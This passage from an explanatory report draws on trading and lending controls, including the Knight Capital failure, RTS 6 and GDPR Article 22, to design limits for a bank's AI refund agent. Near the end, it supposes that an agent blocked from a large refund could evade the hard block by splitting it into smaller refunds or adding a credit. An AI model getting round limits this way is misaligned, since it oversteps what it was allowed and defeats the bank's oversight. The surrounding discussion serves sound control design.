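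The refund department could use the same method whenever a policy changes. Before applying the new instruction on late fees, the agent would have to write out the rule it would follow, with a few examples of customers it would refund and customers it would refuse. An employee who read "refund all late-payment fees" could see in a minute that the agent had left out the outage.

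## What limits on automated trading and lending have shown

Banks and brokers let software commit money long before AI agents existed. Trading algorithms set the timing, price and quantity of share trades, and scoring systems grant loans. Both often act before anyone looks at the decision, so limiting the size of each transaction has never been enough to control them.

### The rules for trading software

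The main American rule is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would push a customer's total, or the broker's own, above a preset credit or capital threshold. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders.

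The SEC's market access rule sets no lower threshold for software than for people. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which proposed the rule, lists both computer malfunction and human error as causes of erroneous orders.

The European Union wrote separate rules for algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires several checks before an order reaches the market:

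- Maximum order values and volumes block unusually large orders.
- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Message limits cap how many times a firm can submit, change or cancel orders.
- A throttle counts how often the system has applied a trading strategy. After a set number of repeats it disables the system until a designated employee switches it back on.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders but can't undo completed trades.

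The maximum order value resembles a clerk's approval limit, and the throttle is the model for the repetition limit in the refund agent's schedule. RTS 6 also includes a form of probation. Before launching an algorithm, a firm must limit the value and number of its orders, and these limits should be cautious even if the algorithm has worked well on another exchange.

Before the firm can send an order that these checks have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it for that trade only. By that standard, the head of department at the invented bank couldn't raise the refund agent's daily cap alone on a busy Friday.

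Firms that trade without algorithms don't have to follow RTS 6, but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, still expects them to have controls against erroneous orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. The pop-up that a Citigroup trader dismissed in 2022 was a soft block. ESMA requires hard blocks but only recommends soft ones.

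### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders that were already complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. Knight left the old code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

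In late July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The software reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, the server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled. Another part of Knight's systems had registered that those orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the server.

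Senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. They left the system connected to the market while they looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which let Power Peg run on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

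### The missing controls

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing orders leaving this system with those entering it, and no procedure for halting it when it behaved strangely. The firm also had no overall capital threshold that could automatically block orders.

The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

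Several of today's controls would have reduced the loss:

| Control | Likely effect at Knight |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum order value | Almost none, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each |
| Price collar | Might have blocked some orders in the 37 stocks whose prices moved more than 10% |
| Message limit | Would have stopped the orders if Knight had set it low enough |
| Throttle on repeated execution | Would have stopped them early, provided its counter worked |
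| Capital threshold that blocks orders | Would have stopped them once the position reached the threshold |
| Kill function | None until somebody used it, and none on completed trades |

If a throttle had limited each customer order to 100 trades, the 212 orders would have produced 21,200 trades, about 0.5% of the actual number. A proportional loss would have been about $2.4 million, although the actual loss would have depended on how prices moved.

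But Power Peg's counter was a kind of repetition limit, and it failed because Knight moved it without testing it. A throttle inside the same code could have failed the same way. The refund agent's counter should therefore run in separate software, and the bank should test it after every change to the counter or the agent.

ESMA's briefing covers this type of fault. When an algorithm splits an order, ESMA expects the firm to add up the smaller orders and check that their total doesn't exceed the original. A bank could check refunds the same way, by comparing the total already refunded on a charge with the charge itself.

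When Knight failed, Rule 15c3-5 already required firms to block orders that exceeded a capital threshold. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. After the 2012 failure, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

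### How much the limits have saved

The Knight case shows what can happen without working limits, but not how much money limits save in general. The best figure for a successful block comes from 2022, when Citigroup's systems stopped $255 billion of a mistyped share basket. That figure overstates the saving, because the shares would still have had some value after a sale, and the trader might have cancelled the order before all of them were sold.

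Regulators' inspections show more about whether firms have limits than about what the limits achieve. After a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' checks on orders. They found that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but practices varied and weren't always robust. In the United States, *Market Access Rule*, from the broker regulator FINRA, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among its findings. Some firms also wrongly exclude certain types of order from their checks.

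ESMA expects firms to record how often each control blocks an order. This would help them adjust the limits, but the count doesn't measure the losses prevented, because some of the blocked orders would have been valid and people might have caught some of the bad ones anyway. If a limit never blocks an order, the firm could be making no large errors, or the limit could be far too high.

There is therefore little evidence that trading limits reduce losses. They would probably stop a runaway system, since the mechanism is simple and Knight's losses grew for as long as the orders continued. But a bank can't use evidence from trading to estimate how much a £350,000 daily cap would save in a refund department.

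### How lenders limit automated approval

A lender's scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income, existing debt and past repayments. The lender then decides which products the software may approve, up to what amount and at what score. For unsecured personal loans, an invented lender might use these rules:

| Score | Up to £5,000 | £5,001 to £15,000 | Above £15,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
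| 700 or more | Software approves | Software approves | A person decides |
| 620 to 699 | Software approves | A person decides | A person decides |
| Below 620 | Software refuses | Software refuses | Software refuses |

The lender can work out the lowest acceptable score from its past loans. Suppose a £5,000 loan earns £400 if the borrower repays it and loses £3,000 if the borrower defaults. With a probability of default p, the loan is worth making when

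£400 × (1 − p) > £3,000 × p

which is true when p is below about 11.8%. If about 12% of past borrowers with scores just under 620 defaulted, 620 is a sensible cut-off.

The scorecard's limit varies with the risk of the case, unlike a clerk's fixed £5,000 refund limit. A refund agent's limit would also vary with risk if the bank set it by type of claim.

The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), which are still in force, cover automated approval. Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making* reproduces the main passage. Under the guidelines, a lender should spell out the powers and limits of each decision-maker and of any automated model. These powers and limits should reflect the lender's maximum exposures and the make-up of its loan book, including how much it has lent in one region or industry. Where relevant, the lender should also limit how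 long delegated powers last or the size of approvals.

The passage covers people and software together and doesn't say which should have the higher limit, but models have to meet extra conditions. Lenders should understand a model's method, data, assumptions and limitations, check it for bias and be able to trace its results, according to Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*. *Publication alert*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, adds that how lenders use models should suit the loan's size and complexity and the type of borrower. A lender that follows this would let software approve a £3,000 personal loan more readily than a loan to build an office block.

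Lenders can also check their scorecards against later defaults. If a lender expects 500 of 10,000 borrowers to default and 600 do, it knows that the scorecard has become less accurate or that the economy has worsened. Refunds provide no such check, because a customer who receives an undeserved one keeps the money and the bank sees no later sign of the mistake. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they refuse, since they never find out whether those people would have repaid.

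### When borrowers can ask for a person

European data protection law focuses more on the applicants whom software turns down. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if the law authorizes it. When a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

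In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. So lenders can't get around Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every result. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of how such a system used their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it clearer that lenders may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

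The EU's AI Act will add duties. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the act classes credit scoring as high-risk but not AI in trading. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and lenders that use these systems must assign the oversight to competent staff. Neither the act nor the GDPR requires a person to approve every loan.

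An amending law moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A type of system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that often changes the model behind its AI agent might lose this exemption sooner than one that keeps an old scorecard.

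Refusing a mortgage clearly has a significant effect on the applicant. Refusing a £30 refund probably doesn't, though refusing a £5,000 one might. Article 22 requires human review when the customer objects, whatever the sum, whereas an approval limit requires it when the sum is large. A bank that automates decisions about people's money may need both safeguards.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

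Trading algorithms and scorecards have mostly followed fixed logic. Power Peg repeated the same error millions of times, and engineers could later read the code to see why. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so reading its instructions doesn't show exactly what it will do.

A hard block works the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the request, because it checks the order or payment itself. ESMA reports that some trading firms use generative AI and other advanced systems to produce signals, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It keeps the same set of controls for these firms but tells them to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits.

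Limits like these fit less well when an agent can reach the same result by another route. A trading algorithm can do little except send, change and cancel orders, and all of these can pass through one checkpoint. A refund agent might also be able to waive fees or grant goodwill credits. If the bank's systems block a £9,000 refund, the agent could try two refunds of £4,500, or a smaller refund and a credit.

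ESMA says traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. The refund agent's cap of £5,000 per customer in 30 days would prevent two refunds of £4,500, but it would not cover the credit unless the bank counted every kind of payment to that customer.

Repetition is also harder to define for an agent. ESMA lets a firm omit the throttle if its strategies don't involve preset repeats and the firm explains why. An agent that reads each claim afresh and takes different steps every time could make the same mistake about late fees in every case, even though it might seem to qualify for this exception. The bank therefore has to count results, such as refunds of the same fee, rather than the agent's steps.

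The errors may also look different. Knight had taken on billions of dollars of shares, so its staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, though they couldn't find the cause. An agent's wrong refunds are much harder to spot. The trading controls are therefore a better guide to stopping a runaway agent than to finding one that judges claims badly.

A refund department is easier to protect than a trading firm in one respect. Knight's trades went through at once, so a kill function could have cancelled only the orders still waiting. The invented bank holds every refund for at least two hours. The agent approves about £75,000 of refunds in that time on a normal day, so a kill function could cancel at least that much, as long as somebody notices the error and knows how to use the kill function.

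The bank can find out in advance whether its limits work. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before they use them and again after major changes or incidents. The bank could have the agent approve the same £30 refund 1,000 times on a test copy of its systems and see whether the counter stops it at 100. A similar test in 2005 could have shown Knight that Power Peg's counter no longer worked.
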